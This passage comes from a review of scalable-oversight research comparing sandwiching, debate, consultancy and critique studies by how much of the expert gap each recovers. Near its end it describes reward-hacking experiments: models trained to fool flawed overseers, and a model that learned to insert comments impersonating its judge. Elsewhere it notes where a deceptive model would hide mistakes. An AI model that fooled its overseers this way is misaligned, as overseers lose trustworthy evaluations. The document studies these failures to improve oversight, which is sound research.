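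43% + (57% × 57.2%) ≈ 76%

The real participants scored 75.4%. This match is closer than the assumptions justify, because the assistant was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, but the real score was 76.8%, and the participants' searches of the story may explain this larger gap.

This strategy is a problem for measuring progress because it depends on people knowing things that the model does not. A team can use it to outscore both its members without anyone evaluating an argument or spotting an error. As models improve, they come to know nearly everything that non-expert overseers know, and the strategy then amounts to copying the model. If the baseline is the model's score alone, the gap recovered falls to zero. A high score from 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of how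 well the same method works on a later model.

The reanalysis doesn't show that participants used it. Hard questions tend to produce long conversations and wrong answers, so careful checkers would show the same pattern as people who deferred. The QuALITY results don't fit the explanation either, and Recchia and colleagues suggest only that people and the assistant may have contributed different skills there. In their own first experiment, on subjects that participants knew little about, short conversations were not associated with better answers. That is consistent with their account, because such participants would have few answers of their own to rely on.

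Wider research on people working with AI has found similar results. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, it found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. By this comparison, teams did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. When the AI was better than the people, the team usually did worse than the AI alone, and when the people were better, the team did better than either alone. Most of these experiments did not involve overseeing a model, but overseers are usually worse at the task than the model they oversee.

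### Giving people only the doubtful cases

If people help mainly where they are better than the model, one solution is to find those cases and give people only those. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked raters from Prolific whether each sentence was accurate. They used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct label. The ordinary raters were thus the bottom layer of the sandwich, a fact-checking model was the middle, and the trained fact-checkers were the top.

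The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained on demonstrations by skilled raters. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict as the model's confidence.

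The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, who could also search the web, were right on 75.1%. The majority vote of several raters was right on 80.6% according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right on 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdict on these 280 sentences and the model's on the other 1,638, which gave a combined accuracy of 89.3%.

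They then tested whether the model's help would make raters more accurate on the doubtful sentences. The model had done worse than the raters on these sentences, so there was reason to doubt that it would. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the model's output, and a tenth saw none of it. Accuracy rose by more than chance could explain only when raters saw the search results and selected quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict. Individual raters with this evidence got 73.3% right, compared with 67.3% for raters without help.

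Splitting the sentences by whether the model's verdict was correct shows why. When the verdict was correct, raters who saw the evidence got 79.3% right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help, and when it was wrong they did no worse than raters without help. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict got 86% right when the model was right, but did clearly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing outputs side by side, a very simple form of debate, avoided the losses but brought no gains.

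This is directly relevant to what Recchia and colleagues found. Their participants saw a conclusion first and then looked for evidence, while the successful group at DeepMind saw evidence and had to reach a conclusion. The DeepMind result does not establish that showing only evidence works better than open consultancy, because the evidence-only group's lead over the group that saw the full output was small enough to be chance.

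The advantage also did not last when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when the raters' majority vote replaced the model's verdict on the 280 doubtful ones. The last column uses the accuracy of the model alone as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all sentences | Gap recovered |
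|---|---|---|
| The model | 87.7% | 0% |
| Raters without help, first round | 89.3% | 13% |
| Raters shown evidence only, intermediate round | 91.3% | 29% |
| Raters without help, final round | 90.3% | 21% |
| Raters shown evidence only, final round | 90.5% | 23% |
| Raters shown evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, final round | 88.9% | 10% |

The best result, 91.3%, comes from comparing assisted raters who had probably taken part before with the unassisted raters of the first round, so practice may account for part of the gain. In the final round, where the two groups worked at the same time, evidence made almost no difference, and on the doubtful sentences individual raters were less accurate with the full output than with no help. The number of votes per sentence also changed between rounds, so small differences between rows mean little.

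Combining raters and model by confidence was more reliable than assisting the raters, since it beat the model alone in every round. However, it depends on a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to report their results, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences. The method also doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, and a deceptive model would make its mistakes there, in the 85% of cases that nobody checked.

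### Critiques of a model's work

Before the first sandwiching experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, June 2022) tested giving raters help instead of answers. OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The gain was similar on summaries that other people had written to be deliberately misleading, so this is one of the few early studies to test oversight against deliberate deception. Larger models wrote more useful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them, so even large models may have noticed problems they did not describe. The study counted flaws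 found and had no expert ceiling, so it yields no gap score.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the approach from summaries to computer code, using a model based on GPT-4 called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they knew what a good review should find. The contractors came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than they did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, but they caught only about as many real bugs as CriticGPT. The test was unusually realistic because most of the code came from OpenAI's own training process.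 Even so, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Helping people say what they want

In February 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied the sandwich design to a different problem. Their overseers tell a model what kind of website they want instead of checking a finished answer, and the model writes a detailed specification. People who aren't software developers tend to leave out most of what a developer would need to know, and they can't easily tell from the finished code what has gone wrong.

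The proposed method breaks the specification into a tree of smaller decisions, and the system asks the user about them one at a time. Most questions ask the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each part, the system summarises the user's preferences so far and revises the remaining questions. For example, when specifying a university website, it asks the user to rank aims such as helping people find information and attracting applicants, then uses the ranking in the final document.

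In each of the 37 test cases, the language model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user. Zhou and colleagues gave it a full specification, based on a real website, of what that user secretly wanted. They chose DeepSeek-R1 because GPT-5 and Claude would not stay in the role or answer that they didn't know or didn't care. On 272 sample questions, two human annotators gave the same answer 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their shared answers 68% of the time. One hired person also tried the system on 10 cases, and the specifications became more accurate as that person answered more questions, as they did with the simulated users.

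No human expert judged the specifications either. A language model broke each target document into a checklist, and another, Qwen3, counted how many items the new specification satisfied. Human annotators rejected only 0.5% of the checklist items as unreasonable, and three models mostly agreed on the scores. This is evidence that the checklist was sensible and the marking consistent, but weaker evidence that an experienced developer would have given the same marks. Human judges scored some of the finished websites and also preferred those built with the new method.

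The table gives the share of checklist items satisfied, depending on which model wrote the specification. The coding tools worked only from the user's first request. In the free conversation, the model could ask any question.

| Model | Coding tool alone | Free conversation | Step-by-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
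| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% is relative to free conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest result in the table. The coding tool did better than that without asking any questions. Compared with the better alternative for each model, the step-by-step method gained about 17 points with GPT-5, 9 with Gemini and 2 with Claude. The method's apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on the model, and a single score would hide this.

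The experiment also differs from sandwiching as Cotra described it, because the overseer has the knowledge the model lacks. The simulated user has the complete target document, and the model has to find out what is in it. The method could be a good way to learn what people want without showing whether they would notice a false claim or a hidden flaw. The study had no condition in which the model tried to mislead its user.

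Zhou and colleagues trained on the overseers' feedback, which most sandwiching studies don't do. They used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model to ask better questions, penalizing it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". On the full specifications, this raised the score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on how well the result matched the target document raised it to 55.9%. But the second reward uses expert data, which Cotra said must stay out of the non-experts' process, so only the first gain, of about one point, is evidence of what non-expert supervision can do on its own.

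## Studies with human judges of a debate

In most of the experiments so far, people worked with one model and had to find its mistakes themselves. Debate gives part of that job to a second adviser, who wins by exposing the first adviser's mistakes. Two years before Cotra proposed sandwiching, researchers were planning experiments on whether debate helps poorly informed judges.

### A plan from 2019

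Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They suggested that people play all three roles, because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. Two experts in a field such as law, physics or football would argue for opposing answers to a question that the field has settled. One would lie, and a layperson would pick the winner.

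The plan has most of what sandwiching needs. The debaters know more than the judge, and the agreed answer provides the ceiling. Irving and Askell added some conditions that matter only for debate. The wrong answer has to be plausible, a full proof of the right one has to be too long to fit in the debate, and the judge has to be able to check some facts. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters have seen would be useless, because the judge couldn't check any of their claims.

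They informally tried a few debates on theoretical computer science. In the first, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

Irving and Askell also suspected that debate amplifies whatever judgment a person brings to it, so it would help people above some threshold of ability and mislead people below it. They offered this only as an intuition, but if it is right, a debate score depends on the judges as much as on the method.

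A team at OpenAI that included Irving continued this work in the second half of 2019. Barnes and Christiano describe its aim in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* as finding ways for evaluators to get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read each story and wrote a short argument for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. The writers also picked up to three snippets from the story as evidence. 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose between the two answers. They could open the story but had only 90 seconds, so lack of time made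 them non-experts.

Workers did best when they saw the snippets but not the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, workers got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and snippets, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who answered a survey wrote that they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

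The two arguments in this study did not respond to each other, so the study left out rebuttal, the part of debate that is supposed to expose lies. In a follow-up six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to rebut the original arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. These judges got 74.8% right with the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals too. The differences were not statistically significant.

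These judges could also abstain, which makes their scores hard to compare with those from studies where everyone had to answer. On the questions they answered, they were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses so that judges earned more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, judges with and without arguments gave almost the same share of wrong answers, about 13% to 14%.

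Neither study measured how well a careful reader would do on its questions. The gap recovered is negative whatever that score would have been, because the judges scored lower with arguments than with snippets alone. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average. A better explanation may be that some questions were about matters such as a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible.

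### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Debaters could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to end the debate. The judge's score dropped slightly with each extra round. This discouraged long debates, because debaters with unlimited time could have quoted the whole story and removed the gap in knowledge between debaters and judges that the experiment was meant to test. In the debates between people, judges saw about 3.5% of the story.

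The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, six members of the research team and a master's student. All of them worked as both debaters and judges, so the experts and non-experts came from the same group and differed only in that the experts had read the story.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The difference was barely statistically significant. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues began collecting data in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June.

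Debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert, mainly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

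For the ceiling, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters after each session whether the official answer was really correct. The debaters thought about 3% of the answers were wrong and 10% were arguable. Counting each arguable one as half right gives an estimate of about 92.5%. For the floor, 50% is reasonable, since in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The gap recovered is then:

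- human debate: (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 80%
- human consultancy: 56%
- AI debate: 66%
- AI consultancy: 71%

All four conditions look like successes, but only human debate succeeded when Michael and colleagues also scored their judges with a rule that penalised confident mistakes and long sessions. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates, which is better than that baseline, and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, which is worse.

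Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the story from the judges and tried to make the models better debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system used the one that a model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

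The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. Their confidence was informative about whether they were right, unlike that of the groups in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. When Khan and colleagues kept only the answers given with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the debates remained, and 94% of those answers were right.

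Khan and colleagues measured the floor in a later experiment, in which judges saw only the question and the two options. These judges got 60% right, but on a different set of 24 questions. No human judge in the study read the stories, so the ceiling comes from Pang and colleagues, whose annotators got 89% on the hard part of QuALITY with unlimited time. With these figures, debate recovered (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or 97%, of the gap.

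That figure is too high because the 89% ceiling is too low. Pang and colleagues' annotators chose among four options, while these judges chose between two. Khan and colleagues had also kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly, and they expected experts to score above 89%. Debate recovered 86% of the gap if the ceiling is the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated, and 70% if it is a perfect score. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 95% to 98%, which would be more than 120% of the gap under the 89% ceiling.

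GPT-4-Turbo's debates helped judges more than GPT-4's had, though consultancy scores were nearly the same in the two studies (78% and 80%). The newer model and the selection of arguments probably explain part of that difference. Khan and colleagues also tested debates between weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, and judges of those debates were less accurate.

### Judges who already had an opinion

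*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many people have views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. AI debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When judges heard a single AI consultant instead, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

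Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs the most. For sceptical judges, it mainly reduced overconfidence. The overall score therefore depends on which judges the researchers recruit, and the gain from debate would probably have been smaller with more sceptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to Cotra's idea of an expertise gap. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on 10 scientific and technical topics that few people know well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, using only knowledge from its training, with no hidden text to quote. The researchers recruited 507 participants through Prolific, choosing them so that about half started out with a false belief about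 the general topic. Each participant judged a single case.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Another group watched a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than chance.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because that group started below chance. Answering by coin toss would have raised the group's accuracy to about 50%, achieving roughly half of the gain. The reported percentages imply groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, the final score for debate is only about one and a half standard errors above chance, and its 9-point lead over consultancy is little more than one standard error. Debate did move people towards the truth, but the study is weak evidence that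 it leaves them more accurate than a coin toss or a single adviser would.

Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of small groups, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### Why the scores do not share a scale

The table applies the gap-recovered formula to the main results. The floor is the judges' score without the arguments, except in the study by Michael and colleagues, where it is chance. The ceiling for the last two rows is a perfect score, because the researchers had verified answers but did not test experts.

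| Study | What the judges lacked | Floor | With debate | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Time to read the story | 73.3% | 71.7% | Not measured | Below 0 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read the story | 74.8% | 72.2% | Not measured | Below 0 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The story | 50% | 78% | 92.5% | 66% |
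| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reliable knowledge of COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 100% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of obscure science | 41.3% | 57.6% | 100% | 28% |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank debate methods, because the three high scores all come from studies that hid a story from the judges. Hiding a story creates a different problem from choosing people who lack expertise.

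Hiding a story from the judges gives cleaner measurements than hiring non-experts. Judges who have not read the story are all equally ignorant of it, whereas some of the non-experts that Bowman and colleagues hired did not need the assistant. The knowledge gap also stays the same size as models improve, because a better model does not change what the judge has read. Researchers can measure the ceiling on judges' accuracy by giving them the story.

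But oversight is probably easier when a story is hidden from the judge than when the model has superior skills. A judge who has not read a story can still understand any sentence from it, so one genuine quotation can supply the missing knowledge. Someone who knows no medicine may read the decisive sentence in a clinical trial report and not realise that it settles the question. Irving and Askell's first lay judge had this kind of trouble and did not even understand the question.

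Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment tested only a limited kind of expertise gap and that their result might not hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for differences in reasoning. Khan and colleagues also studied a gap in information rather than in ability. They noted that a liar could invent an alternative plot if the judge had no verified quotations, and that stronger models may know things they can't easily cite.

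Scores were much lower in the two studies without a hidden story. That is what one would expect if expertise gaps are harder to bridge than gaps created by hiding a story, but the studies differed in too many other ways to prove it. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn, used ordinary Prolific participants and deliberately included many with false beliefs. No study has tested the same judges on both kinds of gap, with the same debaters and the same time.

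The judges also differed in ability. Parrish and colleagues kept the better half of their pool for the two-round study, and Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were trained debaters, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged. If debate works only above some threshold of ability, as Irving and Askell suspected, results from selected judges may not apply to ordinary ones. A standard measure would have to specify how to choose judges.

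Consultancy is a poor common yardstick too, because the researchers decide how often the consultant is wrong. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. The overall figure of 74% then implies about 88% when the consultant was honest, if both cases were equally common. If the same judges had faced a consultant who was honest 90% of the time, they would have scored:

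(0.9 × 88%) + (0.1 × 60%) ≈ 85%

That is as good as the 84% they scored with debate. The calculation assumes that judges would behave the same way with a more honest consultant, though they would probably trust such a consultant more. Still, debate's 10-point lead depends on an assumption about how often a real model would argue for a false answer. Assuming that it would do so half the time may be far too pessimistic for an ordinary model. Open consultancy avoids this assumption, because the model's own choices determine how often it is wrong, but Michael, Khan, Carro and their colleagues did not test it.

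### How the comparison decides the result

The one-round study by Parrish and colleagues and the study by Khan and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about whether debate helps people answer QuALITY questions. In both, judges saw arguments for two answers, along with quotations that the two sides had chosen from the story. Parrish and colleagues found that adding the arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the half of the questions described above. Khan and colleagues found that judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and 28 points more accurate than with no help.

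Each study would have reached a different conclusion with the other's comparison. If Parrish and colleagues had compared debate only with the story on its own, debate would have looked mildly helpful, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 71.7%. Khan and colleagues tested quotations without arguments only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The model was much more accurate with the quotations alone, because the debater defending the wrong answer could mislead it more easily in free text. By the standard that Parrish and colleagues used, the arguments lowered accuracy in both studies.

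The two studies used different comparison conditions, so their results mean different things. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add to well-chosen evidence, while Khan and colleagues measured what evidence and arguments add together. Because Khan and colleagues never gave human judges the quotations alone, we can't tell how much of the 28-point gain came from the arguments. The quotations can be counted as part of the debate, since opposing sides selected them, and on that view debate helped in both studies. The comparison conditions don't explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in how much the judges could see.

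## Studies in which a weaker model replaces the human overseer

Samuel Bowman, the first author of the 2022 experiment, estimated that a study large enough to give a clear result usually took several weeks to set up. Even on a simple task, each attempt took a person at least tens of minutes. In the same year he proposed piloting some experiments with a weaker language model in place of the non-expert, which he called artificial sandwiching. A team could test a new oversight strategy this way in a few hours and repeat the test after every change.

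### Bowman's proposal and an objection

The weaker model has to be too weak to solve the task alone but good enough to make a real attempt at supervising. Bowman gave two examples. In one, a small model judges a debate between two larger models about exam questions. In the other, a model that can process only a short text questions one that can process a long document, after being warned that the second model is not always trustworthy.

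Bowman also saw a difficulty with using a small and a large version of the same assistant, since they may differ in skill but not in aims. The small model's best strategy is then to ask the large one for the answer and accept it, which involves no oversight. Debate has a conflict of aims built in, but other oversight methods need another source of conflict, and Bowman had no reliable way to supply one.

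One reader objected that the hard part of sandwiching was getting information about a person's goal into a model, so that it writes the text the person wants even when it is more competent than the person. This reader did not think a conflict of aims was what made sandwiching interesting. Debates about multiple-choice questions skip the problem of conveying goals, because the debaters never have to learn what the judge is trying to do. The reader suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and testing whether it could get the large model to pursue that goal. Zhou and colleagues later did something similar in a website experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 had a secret specification.

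Bowman replied that he was also most interested in piloting techniques that researchers could eventually adapt for human overseers. By that standard, a good result with a model judge is a reason to run the experiment with people, but most of the studies that followed tested only model judges.

### Nine tasks and four judges

The low cost of using models as judges let Kenton and colleagues make about 5 million language model calls, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were two weaker Google models (Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

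In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, including MMLU, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so it was at a disadvantage only in knowledge and skill. The ninth task used images. The table compares debate with the alternatives on the eight text tasks, for judges weaker than the debaters.

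| Debate compared with | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with assigned answers | Better | Better |
| The judge answering alone | Better, except with Gemma 7B | Slightly better with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse with Gemma 7B |
| The judge reading the article | Worse | Does not apply |
| Open consultancy (adviser picks its answer) | Worse | Worse |

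Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat the unaided judge only when the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. This is probably because, without a hidden article, the debaters have no missing facts to quote. They can offer only reasoning, and one of them is arguing for the wrong answer. On tasks without a hidden article, Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

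Kenton and colleagues suggested another explanation, that developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates. They suspected that some training in judging would help. They also found that judges did no better, and often worse, when they reasoned step by step before deciding, perhaps because a weak judge's reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters.

The last row of the table uses a format called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. The preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. Judges found an open consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also doubted right choices more often. Since most choices were right, judges lost at least as much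 accuracy by doubting right choices as they gained by noticing wrong ones.

It is hard to judge these methods by a single score. Recchia and colleagues want every method to beat open consultancy, and open debate did not do so on overall accuracy. But Kenton and colleagues considered it most important for a weak judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong, and debate did much better on that measure.

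### When a critic helps a weak judge

Two years later, debate did beat open consultancy with some model judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a solution and another agreed or disagreed with it, and neither was assigned an answer to defend. The judge, which saw the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct.

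The tasks were competitive programming and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The table shows the gain over open consultancy and, in brackets, the share of problems each model could solve alone.

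| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

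Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's objections instead of treating them as one more opinion. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge did much less checking when a critic was present. The distance between debater and judge does not explain the pattern, because the second pair is further apart than the first and debate did not help it.

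Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that three rounds of debate were no better than one.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. The gain also depended on the prompt's wording, since a simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Suitable tasks were also scarce. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same project, lists datasets the team abandoned because too many answer labels were wrong, and others, including the original ARC-AGI, that its models had already saturated.

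### Training the model under oversight

Cotra wanted the less capable group to train the model, but most studies with human participants only let the participants talk to it. Training takes thousands of judgments, which a weaker model can supply cheaply.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on the decisions of human judges in the studies by Michael, Khan and their colleagues. Before this fine-tuning, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

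Arnesen and colleagues trained the debater by having it debate itself. At each turn it produced two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The reward did not use the correct answers. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones. When they trained a consultant in a similar way, the judge sided with it more often but became no more accurate.

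The trained debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Rebuttal again seemed to matter little, as the average accuracy across the stages of training shows:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side, neither having seen the other's speech | 75% |
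| A debate | 77% |

Debate's 9-point lead over consultancy therefore shrinks to 2 points when the judge simply hears both sides.

Arnesen and colleagues' debaters still had no reason to deceive the judge beyond winning an assigned side. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (Yoav, Juan V and colleagues, 20 April 2025) introduced a stronger reason to deceive, which also addresses Bowman's worry about aims. The project began in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with Julian Michael, first author of the New York University debate study, as mentor.

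In one study, a small Llama 2 model was trained to give one-word clues in a simplified version of the game Codenames. A program playing the partner picks words from a list in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it picks a bad one. The score is the number of good words picked, up to six. The overseer, another program, rewards the model according to its estimate of this score.

Yoav and colleagues deliberately gave the overseers flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it rated some clues too highly. A biased overseer underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue. In one oversight method, a second model pointed out bad words that the partner would pick too soon, and the overseer checked only these critiques. In some runs, the model being trained also earned extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless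 one. The table shows the true scores after training.

| Overseer | Ordinary reward | Extra reward for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent, with critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased, with critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The incentive revealed weaknesses that ordinary training had partly hidden. It lowered the score of the model with a negligent overseer by more than a point, but barely changed the score of the model whose overseer had critiques. Critiques reduced the harm from bias but did not eliminate it, since the biased overseer still misjudged more than a quarter of the clues.

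The incentive also changes the fraction of the gap recovered. With the unassisted negligent overseer as the floor and the flawless one as the ceiling, critiques recovered (2.95 − 2.78) / (3.29 − 2.78), or 33%, under the ordinary reward and (2.87 − 1.73) / (3.29 − 1.73), or 73%, with the extra reward. The fraction more than doubled even though the trained model got slightly worse, because the floor fell much further. Comparing two methods by this fraction therefore requires giving the model the same incentive to cheat in both tests.

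The design provides little evidence about human overseers, because the researchers chose the model overseer's flaws and knew in advance which ones the method would cover. Yoav and colleagues pointed out that their code determined this before any training began. Researchers would have to discover a human overseer's flaws through experiments.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used much more capable models and checked whether the trained model's own answers improved. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model rather than a person rates the answers. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the rater's mistakes. The study trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout.

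With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, earning more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model maintained its accuracy.

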